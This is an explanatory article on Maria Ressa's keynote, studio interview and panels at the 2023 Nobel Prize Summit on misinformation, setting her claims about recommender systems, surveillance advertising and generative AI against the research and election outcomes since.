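# Maria Ressa at the 2023 Nobel Prize Summit "Truth, Trust and Hope"

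## The summit and Ressa's part in it

The 2023 Nobel Prize Summit, *Truth, Trust and Hope*, was a conference on misinformation and public trust in science, held in Washington, DC, and online from 24 to 26 May. The Nobel Foundation, the Stockholm institution behind the Nobel Prizes, hosted it with the US National Academy of Sciences, a society of leading scientists that also advises the American government. Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and one of the two winners of the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, gave the first day's closing keynote, on what social media platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) were doing to journalism and democracy. She returned the next day for a panel of laureates and a working group.

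The same two hosts had organised one previous Nobel Prize Summit, on sustainability, in 2021. The National Academies' *Introduction* (2023) to the Proceedings, the published summary of the event, presents the new topic as following from the old one. Societies need scientific information to cope with pandemics or climate change, and when false claims weaken trust in that information, every other problem becomes harder to solve.

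In a studio interview before the programme began, Vidar Helgesen, the Nobel Foundation's executive director, and Marcia McNutt, a geophysicist and then president of the Academy, explained their aims (Rev, *Nobel Prize Summit 2023 Transcript*, 2023). Helgesen spoke of "very systematic efforts at undermining science", which also undermine the trust that holds a society together. He thought journalists and academics had already described that problem at length, so the summit should ask people to share what works. McNutt wanted to bring "odd bedfellows" together. She gave the example of business, where some companies have been a prominent source of disinformation about climate change, while others find that this disinformation gets in the way of serving the public. The summit was premised on the threat being large and growing, but neither of them gave a figure for its size in the interview.

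On stage, McNutt also cited COVID-19, when misinformation led people to abandon proven measures for useless or dangerous remedies. Helgesen argued that the science, literature and peace prizes are all based on a quest for truth. This partly explains why Ressa, a journalist and peace laureate, spoke last on a day that featured many chemists, physicists and psychologists.

Eleven laureates took part, and more than 700 people attended in person. The National Academies wrote that "several thousand" people from more than 70 countries logged in as the first day opened, with the Philippines among the ten best-represented countries. The National Academies' feature story published a month later, *Nobel Prize Summit Fuels Initiatives to Combat Misinformation and Disinformation* (2023), and its catalogue page for the Proceedings, *2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023), both put the online audience at over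 10,000. Both counts may be right, since the smaller one describes the opening and the larger one all three days.

### The three days

The first day, the "Global Conversation", was the public one. Registration was free and open to anyone, according to the advance notice on Newswise, a distributor of press releases. The organisers divided the day into three "chapters": the history of disinformation, the reasons people believe and spread falsehoods, and the grounds for hope. Most talks were short, and a member of the Academy's staff was ready to sing speakers off the stage if they ran over. The day opened with a performance piece inspired by Samuel Beckett. After lunch, Peter McIndoo interrupted the moderator to announce that all birds are government drones. He then dropped the act and described what he had learned from several years of playing a conspiracy theorist, chiefly that people join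 such movements to belong. Other speakers included Melissa Fleming, who runs communications for the United Nations, the technology critic Tristan Harris, and Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who, like Ressa, has faced both criminal charges and organised abuse online.

The second day, the "Forum of Experts", was by invitation, though anyone else could watch online. More than 200 people from technology, public health, journalism, activism and government attended, according to the National Academies' *Extending the Conversation* (2023). They heard three panels in the morning, split into four working groups after lunch, and came back together to report. Online viewers meanwhile had a separate programme, which included a trial of "deliberative polling", in which people answer questions, discuss the issues in small groups with experts on hand, and then answer the same questions again.

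On the third day, partner organisations ran nine simultaneous "solution sessions", with an emphasis on education. The summit as a whole issued no formal recommendations.

### Maria Ressa

Ressa is a co-founder and the chief executive of Rappler, a Philippine news site that began on a Facebook page in 2012. Its reporting brought it into conflict with Rodrigo Duterte, the country's president from 2016 to 2022. In her keynote, Ressa recalled that the government tried to shut Rappler down in 2018, and that in 2019 she faced eight arrest warrants within about three months, and two more later. This is consistent with Nobel Prize's *Maria Ressa*, the summit's page about her, which states that she had to post bail ten times. Three cases were still open when she spoke in Washington, and she told the audience that she could still go to prison for about a decade. During the same years she was the target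 of organised online abuse, at one point receiving about 90 hate messages an hour. The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2021 peace prize to her and the Russian editor Dmitry Muratov for their "efforts to safeguard freedom of expression". Her book about these events, *How to Stand Up to a Dictator*, came out in November 2022.

She therefore came to the summit as both a witness and an analyst. She had built a company on Facebook and, in her own phrase, drunk the Kool-Aid, before she saw people use the same platform against her. Few of the scientists in the room could have had such detailed knowledge of how these campaigns work. But her case was extreme, since she was a prominent journalist whom a government wanted to silence, and it cannot by itself show how much false information affects ordinary users in other countries. The Daily Tribune's *Maria Ressa* page later carried a report, on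 1 December 2026, that she had opened the prosecution's case against Duterte at the International Criminal Court, testifying about the killings in his "drug war" and Rappler's difficulties in documenting them.

At the summit Ressa spoke on four occasions:

- On 24 May she gave the closing keynote. She had planned on about 20 minutes and took 37, hurrying through a long set of slides.
- About half an hour later she sat down in the broadcast studio with Sumi Somaskanda of BBC News, who presented the livestream. McNutt and Helgesen joined them towards the end. Ressa used the interview to say more about the newest AI systems, for which the keynote had left little time.
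- On the morning of 25 May she joined a panel called "Truth + Trust = Hope" with three laureates from the sciences, Martin Chalfie, Richard Roberts and David MacMillan. Laura Lindenfeld, who trains scientists in communication at Stony Brook University, moderated. The question was what scientists can do to earn trust.
- That afternoon she took part in the working group "Hope with a Plan", where she presented the 10-Point Plan, a list of demands to governments that she and Muratov had launched the year before.

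The summit's own listing does not quite match this. The Nobel Prize site's page about Ressa lists her in two sessions on 24 May, one from 14:00 to 15:30 and the other, with the keynote, from 15:30 to 17:15, and has nothing for 25 May. But she has no lines in Rev's transcript of the earlier session. During its closing panel, on free speech and misleading information, the moderator, Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council, mentioned that Ressa was in the audience and would close the day later. He brought her up because Ayyub had just described how false stories and doctored screenshots had portrayed Ayyub as an enemy of India, and he said Ressa had been through much the same. So her listing in the earlier session is either a mistake or left over from a plan that changed.

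### Misinformation, disinformation and two kinds of AI

Speakers at the summit used its central term, "misinformation", in different ways. In the broad sense, it means false or misleading information, whether or not anybody intends to deceive. Disinformation is the part that people spread on purpose. On stage, however, "misinformation" often meant only honest error. Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, gave the example of an aunt who passes on something exciting without realising that it is false. Alberto Ibargüen, head of the Knight Foundation, which sponsored the event, made the same distinction between a mistake and an intention to mislead.

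The distinction between misinformation and disinformation is simple in principle but hard to apply, because it depends on intent, which changes as a story travels. Rachel Kuo, who studies the history of disinformation at the University of Illinois, described how a political party or government may plant a claim that later reaches a family's WhatsApp group, where the aunts and uncles who forward it believe it. It is then unclear when the claim stops being disinformation. Kuo doubted that sorting true from false was the main task, and wanted people to ask who gains or keeps power when a story spreads. Ressa leaned the same way. Early in her keynote she asked the audience to say "disinformation, not misinformation", because she thought "misinformation" made something deliberate look like an accident.

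When speakers complained about "algorithms", they mostly meant recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what each user of a platform sees. A recommender system records what a person watches, clicks and shares, compares that record with other users' behaviour, predicts which posts or videos will hold the person's attention, and puts those at the top. A false post can reach millions of people without anyone at the company reading or approving it, as long as the system predicts that it will hold their attention. Harris told the audience that each swipe on TikTok or YouTube makes a supercomputer work out the perfect next item from what three billion other people have watched. Harris and Ressa both counted this as AI, and as the first kind most people had encountered.

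Generative AI is newer than recommender systems, and it produces text, images, sound or video on request, where a recommender system only selects from things that already exist. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI familiar to the public, on 30 November 2022, just under six months before the summit. Ressa remarked that her book had appeared at about the same time. The proceedings showed how new the technology was. Harris mentioned a fake picture of an attack on the Pentagon that had circulated a day or two earlier. Kelly Stoetzel, who moderated the day, played three clips of the music used to bring speakers on stage and asked which one a human had composed. Most hands went up for the second, which was correct, and Stoetzel found the result "kind of relieving somehow".

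### The surviving record

The first day is well documented. Nobel Prize's *Truth, Trust and Hope* page has the video, and a transcript from Rev, a transcription company, covers nearly nine hours, including studio interviews. The transcript is reliable on what people talked about but less so on who was speaking. It attributes McIndoo's speech about birds to Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel laureate in physics, and a talk by the political scientist Hahrie Han to Kuo. It also gets some words wrong, giving the year 1986 in Ressa's keynote as "1980, $86" and "nones", the survey term for Americans without a religion, as "nuns".

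The second day is less well documented. A YouTube playlist of the whole event includes video of it, but the main written source is the Proceedings, in which rapporteurs condensed each session into a few pages and quoted only occasional sentences. Most of the printed record of Ressa's panel with the other laureates is therefore a rapporteur's paraphrase.

*Seeking Truth* (2023), from the National Academies, summarizes Ressa's keynote fairly on the whole, but it differs from the transcript in some details. Looking back on the worst of the attacks, Ressa told the audience that she "was getting 90 hate messages per hour". In the summary she "receives 90 attacks per hour", as if they were still coming in at that rate in May 2023. More seriously, the summary changes her warning that countries are "electing illiberal leaders, democratically", meaning that voters put such leaders in office through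 real elections after years of manipulation online. *Seeking Truth* states instead that many authoritarian rulers "have been illiberally elected", which implies that the elections were flawed and loses her argument.

The transcript has errors too. When Ressa urged her listeners to embrace their worst fear, it has her saying "you rub it of its sting", while the rapporteurs' summary has "rob", which is obviously correct. The summary also includes a question she wanted the audience to face, which was what people will sacrifice for the truth. In the transcript she announces a question there but none follows, perhaps because it was on a slide. A reader can usually work out what she said by comparing the two versions. For the panel and the working group on 25 May, the printed summary can be checked only against the video, and it is better evidence of the points Ressa made than of her exact words.

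## Ressa's case against the platforms

In her keynote, Ressa argued that disinformation results from how the large platforms make money, and that correcting individual falsehoods therefore does not address the cause (Rev transcript).

Ressa began by asking people to say "disinformation" instead of "misinformation". She defined disinformation as "when power and money" use the information system to manipulate people. She suspected that Americans preferred the milder word because a powerful technology lobby used it to whitewash what was happening. She called this her own theory and offered no evidence for it, but the rest of her argument doesn't depend on it.

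A platform collects everything a person posts, along with many other traces, and builds a model of that person. Ressa told the audience to replace the word "model" with "clone", and objected that the companies treat the clone as their property although nobody gave them permission. She calls this business surveillance for profit. The companies then pool everyone's clones in one database and use it for micro-targeting, which means choosing the message for each person based on data about them. She compared it to a psychiatrist selling a patient's darkest secret to the highest bidder.

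"Clone" overstates how much the software captures about a person. A recommender system has to predict fairly well what someone will click on next, but it can be wrong about nearly everything else. A rough model is still enough for Ressa's argument, because an advertiser or propagandist only needs to do somewhat better than chance across a large population.

She said that the production and distribution of news separated in 2014. Newsrooms still produced the news, but American technology companies now decided who saw it. In her view, these companies had become gatekeepers without taking on an editor's responsibility for what they distributed. She blamed one feature in particular, the friend-of-friend recommendations that platforms use to grow each person's network. In a chapter of her book, she argues that this feature "broke democracy" by sorting people into separate realities.

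Disinformation campaigns exploit this arrangement by heaping abuse on people until they stop speaking, and by astroturfing, or faking grassroots support to make a fringe opinion look popular. Ressa asked the audience to imagine a million tweets from accounts with blue verification marks saying the summit was in New Delhi. People outside the hall would believe it, she said. This is why she repeats in most of her speeches that without facts there is no truth, without truth there is no trust, and without all three there is no shared reality and no democracy.

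### The attacks on Ressa

Her own case is the best documented example. *Maria Ressa: Fighting an Onslaught of Online Violence* (International Center for Journalists, 2021), produced with Rappler and computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, analysed 399,131 tweets from December 2019 to February 2021 and about 56,400 Facebook posts and comments from 2016 to 2021. Ressa told the summit that the researchers had examined "half a million attacks", but the total was about 455,000 messages directed at her, including friendly ones. Of 9,433 comments on her professional Facebook page, 54% were attacks and 4% were supportive.

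The figure of 90 hate messages an hour is Ressa's own count on Facebook "at one point" after Rappler published an investigation of state-linked disinformation in October 2016. It describes a peak and does not come from the researchers' data.

Her other two figures match the study. Almost 60% of the abuse attacked her professional credibility, typically by calling her a liar or the "Queen of Fake News", and over 40% was personal, which she described as an attempt to tear down her spirit. In the most explicit abuse, attacks on credibility made up 45% on her own Facebook page, 56% on Twitter and 70% in posts elsewhere on Facebook. The study probably undercounts the abuse, because its software worked mainly on English and mixed English–Tagalog text, detected perhaps half of the abusive English messages, and had no access to private messages. However, Rappler supplied much of the material and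 was a party to the dispute.

The study also found signs of coordination. According to The Conversation, a 2016 Rappler investigation had found that three people were behind 26 fake Facebook accounts that were influencing nearly three million others. Facebook later removed some networks of fake accounts. In May 2017 a blogger close to Duterte promoted the hashtag #ArrestMariaRessa and the claim that foreigners owned Rappler. Duterte repeated the ownership claim in his State of the Nation address that July, and the first subpoena arrived just over a week later. Ressa told the summit that a year had passed between the online lies and the speech, but the study's timeline shows a gap of two months for the ownership claim.

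Ressa told the researchers that if she wanted to know what the government would do next, she only had to look at social media. Her remark suggests that the same people planned the posts and the prosecution, and that the posts prepared the public for a decision already taken. Whether or not the posts led to the prosecution, the study shows that people used Facebook as a weapon and that Facebook did little to stop them. It cannot show whether Facebook's ranking of posts spread the abuse further than a list of the newest posts would have.

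### Do lies spread six times faster?

Ressa supported that point with a single number. She said all the systems that connect us "spread lies faster than facts, six times faster", and called this the original sin. Tristan Harris also used the number on the same stage. It comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), a study by three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

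The researchers collected about 126,000 Twitter "cascades" from 2006 to 2017, each made up of an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that followed it. About three million people took part. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories true, false or mixed. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. But true stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000, so the famous ratio is between false stories and the unusual true ones that spread that far. A more reliable result is that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for the age, activity and following of the account that posted them.

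Fact-checkers choose which stories to check, and they may pick the more sensational falsehoods. To test for this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students judge another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had checked, and found a nearly identical pattern.

Their explanation is awkward for Ressa. When they removed the accounts that a detection program identified as bots, false news still spread more than true news. The people who spread it had fewer followers than those who spread true news, so follower counts did not explain the gap either. They concluded that humans were more likely to pass on false news, probably because it was more novel. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, but anger, the emotion Ressa stresses, does not stand out in their results. They also did not test any ranking algorithm. Twitter only began to rank its main timeline in 2016, so for most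 of the years in the data users saw the newest posts first.

The study also covers only one platform, whereas Ressa spoke about all of them. Vosoughi and colleagues cite earlier work on about 4,000 Facebook rumours, in which true rumours got more shares per rumour, but they consider that sample too small and too early to be conclusive. Later research on Facebook gives Ressa more support. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that sources of misinformation there drew disproportionate engagement for their number of followers.

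Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the MIT data, comparing only cascades of equal size. The differences between true and false stories in the shape of their spread, such as its depth and breadth, almost entirely disappeared. False stories are more infectious, meaning that each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on, and the bigger cascades that result are deeper and broader because of their size. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) looked at individual retweets instead, and found that false rumours still attracted more of them with cascade size held constant.

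The reanalysis is therefore consistent with Ressa's general point, at least for Twitter up to 2017, but the multiplier can't be treated as a general rule for social media. Juul and Ugander also suggest that lowering the average infectiousness of false news may be enough to limit its spread. A platform could do that by making sharing slower or less rewarding, without judging each story.

### Habits and rewards

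Gizem Ceylan, a behavioural scientist then at Yale, brought evidence to the summit that what people share depends partly on how a platform rewards them. In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) proposed that likes and comments train people to share whatever gets attention, until they do it automatically. They ran four online studies with a total of 2,476 Facebook users, who saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts and decided whether to share each one.

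In the first study, people with strong sharing habits shared 43% of the true headlines and 38% of the false ones, compared with 15% and 6% for people with weak habits. The most habitual 15% of participants accounted for 37% of the false headlines shared. Habitual sharers were also more willing than others to share news that went against their own politics, which is hard to explain if partisanship drives their sharing.

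The fourth study bears most directly on Ressa's argument, because it changed the rewards. For 80 headlines, some participants earned points when they shared a true story or declined a false one, others earned points for the opposite, and a control group earned nothing. Everyone then judged 16 new headlines without rewards. The group trained on accuracy shared 66% of the true headlines, compared with 40% in the control group, but both groups shared 24% of the false ones. Such training would still be useful to a platform, because it would improve what circulates without reducing activity.

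Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* (2025), from a project that checks published psychology, found serious faults in the second study, which had asked whether thinking about accuracy helps habitual sharers. One question about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading. The cut-off for a "weak" habit was below the lowest possible score. Nobody had screened out careless participants, and a person clicking at random would look both habitual and undiscerning. The first study shares several of these faults, so its percentages deserve caution. The reviewers found fewer and smaller problems in the fourth study. Ceylan and colleagues reject most of the criticism and say they have repeated the results many times.

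If the fourth study is right, rewards shape what people share. But its participants pressed a simulated button in a short online task that involved no recommender system or personal data. The study supports a change in platform design, but it did not test surveillance for profit.

### Changing the feed

The most direct test of Ressa's claim is to change what real users see and measure the effects. Researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did this during the 2020 American election and published the results in 2023. They moved some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. According to Bocconi University, turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. In a companion experiment, showing users fewer posts from like-minded sources did not measurably change their attitudes either.

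That seemed to count heavily against the platforms' critics until *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the ranking on as well as off. In 2023 the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who went from the chronological feed to the ranked one used the platform more and moved towards conservative positions. According to the University of St.Gallen, they gave more weight to Republican issues and took more pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine. People who went from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back.

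The reason seems to be that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This could also explain the result at Meta, where users had already spent years with a ranked feed, so switching it off came too late to show its effects. This strengthens Ressa's case that ranking matters, but weakens the hope that removing it would undo the harm.

Nature Asia reports that X's algorithm also ranked traditional news outlets lower and activists higher. That is close to Ressa's point that technology companies had taken over from editors. But the experiment measured opinions and exposure, not whether posts were true, and it found no effect on party allegiance or hostility between the parties. The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023.

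Other researchers have tried to improve ranking instead of removing it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems with 9,386 social media users recruited in 2024. Four aimed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news to improve users' knowledge. It reports less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", in the words of its subtitle. If that holds at the scale of a whole platform, profit and the public good conflict less than Ressa's account implies. A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) suggests why companies may hesitate to remove ranking altogether. A chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, though engagement rose in about a third of the months modelled.

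Together, the experiments show that platform design affects what people see and share, and sometimes what they think. None of them isolates the effect of collecting personal data on the spread of lies, which is central to Ressa's argument. An experiment that did so would need to compare feeds that rank posts using personal data with feeds that rank them without it, and measure whether the posts in each were true.

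### The 10-Point Plan

Ressa's political answer was the 10-Point Plan. Ressa and Muratov (2022), in *A 10-point plan to address our information crisis*, presented it at the Nobel Peace Center in Oslo on 2 September 2022. The two of them head the signatories, and the text speaks for Nobel laureates "from across the world". People vs Big Tech, a campaign network, publishes it in English and eleven other languages. The demands fall very unevenly on their addressees:

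- **Democratic governments (points 1 to 3)** should make technology companies publish independent assessments of their effect on human rights and open up their moderation and algorithms. They should also pass strong privacy laws, condemn attacks on journalists and fund independent media.
- **The European Union (points 4 to 9)** should enforce its Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act strictly enough to change the companies' business model, propose a ban on surveillance advertising, and properly enforce its data protection law. It should also protect journalists in its planned Media Freedom Act, refuse special exemptions for anyone in technology or media laws, and confront the industry's lobbying.
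- **The United Nations (point 10)** should create a special envoy of the Secretary-General for the safety of journalists.

On stage Ressa reduced all this to three points: stop surveillance for profit, stop coded bias, and treat journalism as an antidote to tyranny. The second point had a different meaning in the written plan, where it concerns companies that protect users less well in some countries and languages than in others. In Washington she illustrated it with the film *Coded Bias*, in which a Black student at MIT has to put on a white mask before face-recognition software will detect her. Both are discrimination, but better training data might fix the software, whereas the written demand requires companies to pay for staff who know the local language in every market.

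Six of the plan's ten points are addressed to the EU because it was the only large jurisdiction that had already passed relevant laws. Ressa joked that it was "winning the race of the turtles". The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create or face fines. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed the first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X for its paid verification marks, its archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. Ressa had raised two of these matters in her 2023 keynote: the blue marks, in her New Delhi example, and access to data, on which she urged the audience to comment before a deadline that month. The plan had asked for enforcement that would end harmful amplification, but the fine did not concern how X ranks posts.

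The Act also restricts some targeted advertising. It forbids platforms to target minors with advertisements based on profiling, or anyone on the basis of sensitive data such as religion or health. Other profiling for advertisements remains legal, so the general ban in point 5 requires a new law. The proposed UN envoy would have no power over platforms. The post is meant to bring stronger consequences for crimes against journalists, which is a matter for governments like the one that prosecuted Ressa. The UN had no such envoy when she spoke.

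### #FactsFirstPH

Ressa proposed legislation for the medium term and education for the long term. "In the short term, it's just us", she said. Her example was #FactsFirstPH, an alliance that Rappler and others formed for the Philippine election of May 2022. She drew it as a pyramid with four layers.

In the bottom layer, 16 news organisations that normally compete checked claims together. Ressa admitted that fact checks are "really boring" and do not spread, so in the next layer nearly 150 groups, including churches and businesses, shared the day's fact checks with their own followers. They could add any emotion except anger. Above them, eight academic partners reported every week on which stories propagandists were planting, whom they were attacking and who benefited. They published before peer review so that the findings arrived in time. At the top, lawyers filed more than 20 cases in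 three months to protect the people in the other layers.

The alliance also studied who was connected to whom, identified four clusters of accounts, and recruited "boundary spanners", people who belong to two communities and can carry messages between them. Ressa's slides showed these accounts moving into what she called the center of the Facebook information ecosystem. The Google News Initiative helped pay for the work, which seems at odds with a speech against Big Tech, though Ressa said openly that the alliance had to use the platforms as they were. Like the campaigns it opposed, the alliance organised many accounts to push the same messages every day. The two differ in whether the messages are true and whether the accounts belong to real people.

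From this experience Ressa drew her most hopeful claim, that "inspiration spreads as fast as anger". Her evidence was the alliance's own data, which she showed briefly. But nearly 150 groups had agreed to share the inspiring posts, so the posts' reach reflects that effort as well as the emotion. A fair test would compare inspiring and angry versions of the same fact check with nobody organising the distribution. Published research does not settle the matter. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) analysed 126,301 Twitter cascades and found that emotional wording helps to explain why false rumours spread differently from true ones. The eight emotions they measured include joy and trust but not inspiration. In the MIT data, true stories drew replies with more joy and trust but spread more slowly than false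 ones.

Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the son and namesake of the former dictator, won the election overwhelmingly. In her keynote, Ressa attributed his victory to a campaign of information operations that began in 2014 to restore the family's reputation, and to old-fashioned politics, since the family's supporters had never gone away and allied dynasties brought out the vote. A few months of organised fact-checking did not overcome these advantages. But the alliance's task was to get facts into circulation, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without it, so the result doesn't show that the alliance failed. The landslide also doesn't prove that disinformation elects presidents, because by Ressa's own account Marcos had the dynasties behind him too.

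## Ressa's warning about generative AI and the 2024 elections

Though Ressa called generative AI "exponential, exponential", she spent far less of her keynote on it than on social media. Rappler's staff had already experimented with AI tools, partly because they feared being left behind.

She expanded on this in the studio afterwards, telling Somaskanda that the first generation of AI had exploited people's anger and fear, and that generative AI "will weaponize intimacy", with far worse results (Rev). She didn't explain how, but unlike a feed, a chatbot can respond to one person's doubts for hours, and its owner can learn from whatever that person confides.

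Ressa complained that AI companies were "using us to make their AI better for free" and releasing systems whose effects they admitted they could not predict. The first complaint was largely true of ChatGPT, since OpenAI by default used conversations from ordinary accounts for training, though users got a free tool in exchange. To address the second, she wanted democratic governments to end their "analysis paralysis" and forbid the release of harmful systems.

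Three days after the keynote, Ressa repeated the warning in a Straits Times interview in Singapore. *Releasing AI into the wild 'like open-sourcing the Manhattan Project'* (Dancel, 2023) reports that she expected "bad actors" to use chatbots to stir up hatred, target advertising more invasively and improve the reputations of despots. By October, in a PBS interview published by Bennett and Cuevas, she spoke of loneliness instead of intimacy, and thought the new systems were "set to weaponize" it.

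### Checking the numbers

Ressa supported her case in the studio with several technical figures, most of them wrong in some way. She said that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had "1.5 billion parameters per word" and that its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Both figures are correct for the whole model, which uses the same parameters for every word. She put GPT-4 at one trillion, but OpenAI had not disclosed its size. These mistakes do not weaken her argument, which depends only on the models having grown very fast, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

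She also expected GPT-5 before the end of 2023, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. This error matters a little more because she was arguing that time to act was running out, and governments had longer than she thought. However, OpenAI released several stronger models in between under other names.

The most consequential error was her statement that GPT-4 was writing 40% of new code, which she offered as a sign that the companies could lose control. The number resembles one that GitHub, a Microsoft company, had published for its programming assistant Copilot. GitHub's figure covered only files in which programmers had switched Copilot on, and those programmers decided which suggestions to keep, so it was poor evidence of lost control. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which gives her concern more support than it had in 2023.

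In Singapore she added that even the people coding chatbots saw a "10 per cent or greater chance" of human extinction. The figure probably comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median answer to one question about losing control of advanced AI was 10%. The respondents were researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and few of them built chatbots. The result is a reason to take the risk seriously, but the question concerned future systems rather than ChatGPT.

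### The vaccine and the atom bomb

Ressa wanted governments to treat new AI models like new vaccines. She pointed out that manufacturers had to test their COVID-19 vaccines before the public received them, even though people were dying of the disease.

OpenAI had spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4, with help from more than 50 outside experts. But the company itself chose the tests, judged the results and set the release date. A vaccine maker needs a regulator's approval, and Ressa was right that no American regulator had comparable power over a chatbot.

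The comparison with vaccines is weaker when it comes to what a test could find. A vaccine trial gives a fixed product to some people and a placebo to others, then counts who falls ill. A chatbot has thousands of uses, its maker keeps changing it, and it may harm people who never use it. Tristan Harris had made a related point on stage that afternoon, saying that institutions can deal with a product that injures somebody but are bad at handling slow, cumulative harms such as addiction or loneliness. A trial can show whether a chatbot changes someone's mind in ten minutes, but the effect of chatbots on a country's politics over a decade would be hard to measure this way.

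She also compared generative AI to nuclear weapons. "We have essentially given the crowd access to the atom bomb", she said in the studio, and in Singapore she likened the release of chatbots to "open-sourcing the Manhattan Project". Open-sourcing something means publishing it for anyone to copy and change, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT's model on its own computers and could block users or withdraw it. The phrase better describes models that anyone can download, because no company can recall those.

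The two comparisons also suggest different policies. A regulator that approves a vaccine hopes many people will take it, but no test result would justify giving the public an atom bomb. Ressa said she liked being able to "do lots of stuff" with the new tools, and her request to governments was closer to vaccine approval.

### Other views at the summit

Harris came closest to Ressa's view. He described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, which humanity had lost, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a second contact for which nobody had prepared. But he blamed competition more than the people in charge, and wanted the public to get angry at "bad games" instead of bad executives. Snapchat had put a chatbot called My AI at the top of children's screens, as a friend who would still be there after their other friends had gone to bed, and rivals that held back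 would lose. If he is right, one responsible company cannot solve the problem, which strengthens Ressa's case for government action.

Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who studies false memories, warned specifically about AI-generated "push polls", calls that pose as opinion surveys to plant a claim. She and Irish colleagues had found that after hearing a false suggestion that a politician had cheated on her taxes, people became less willing to vote for her, and some formed false memories of the fraud. Loftus asked the audience to imagine how many such calls AI could make.

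Eric Mead, an illusionist, was calmer about the long run. The National Academies' *Making Sense of Misinformation* (2023) records his argument that people had been through this before, with photography and later with image-editing software, and had learned to cope. Early darkroom experts produced pictures of ghosts for spiritualists, and viewers eventually stopped taking such pictures at face value. In the short term, Mead expected a backlash in which people would distrust digital life and talk more in person.

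That distrust worried Ressa, who said in the studio that the purpose of disinformation is less to make people believe something than "to make you distrust everything". People who doubt every video are harder to fool with a fake one, but a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording more easily. Martin Chalfie, a chemistry laureate, warned the next day against the opposite error, "false trust" in what generative AI produces (National Academies). People need to doubt the right things, and Mead's examples don't show how they would learn to do that with a machine that can converse with them.

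Several speakers wanted to use AI as part of the remedy. Richard Roberts, a laureate in medicine, proposed a "gold standard" database of facts with links to the evidence, which AI developers could use in place of the "rubbish" that went into ChatGPT. Such a source could reduce a chatbot's errors, but somebody would have to decide what counted as settled and keep revising it. The Oxford researcher Philip Howard expected language models to help scientists study the problem, and thought that identifying bad content would take both people and machines. Åsa Wikforss, a philosopher at Stockholm University, suggested that platforms use AI to warn readers about unreliable material. On the second day, a member of the health panel called for "digital authenticity", including digital signatures that show where a text or image comes from. That approach avoids having to detect every fake, but it only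 works if publishers adopt it, and few had.

Stephen King of the foundation Luminate doubted that the law could keep up and expected legislation to take five to ten years at best. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, three years after the European Commission proposed it.

### Did 2024 tip the world?

Ressa closed her keynote by forecasting that 2024 would be "a tipping point to either fascism or democracy". She named the elections in Indonesia, India and the United States as decisive.

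Indonesian voters chose Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom the army dismissed in 1998 over the abduction of activists. His campaign used generative AI to draw him as a cuddly cartoon grandfather. This is close to what Ressa had predicted in Singapore about AI improving reputations, though the campaign did not deceive voters about who had made the image. In India, Narendra Modi won a third term, but his party lost its majority and needed allies to govern. In the United States, Donald Trump returned to office.

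These results do not show a single turn towards either fascism or democracy. They also cannot refute Ressa outright, because the elected leaders she warned about weaken institutions from within, which takes longer than a year. But her claim of a tipping point is hard to test without a date by which the damage must appear.

She had also cited V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that classifies the world's governments, saying that the share of people living under authoritarian rule had jumped from 60% to 72% in a year. The 72% is right for 2022, but V-Dem's previous annual report had put the share at 70%, so most of the jump was a mistake. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* again gave 72%, this time for 2024. By that measure, most people already lived under authoritarian rule when she spoke, and the election year did not change the balance. V-Dem also counted India, one of her three democracies,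 as an autocracy before the vote. *Democracy Report 2025* warned of a possible democratic breakdown in the United States under Trump's second administration, which would fit her account of elected leaders better than her date.

AI fakes were common in the 2024 elections but seem to have had little effect on the results. The International Panel on the Information Environment, launched at the summit, found that generative AI was used in around 80% of the 50 competitive national elections it examined. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Campaigns used AI to translate speeches, for example. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated content had measurably changed the result of the US election,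 though they cautioned that the data were limited.

The year's most dramatic case looked more like Ressa's older complaint about social media platforms than her warning about generative AI. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner. The main allegation concerned accounts, payments and TikTok's promotion of his videos rather than convincing fakes.

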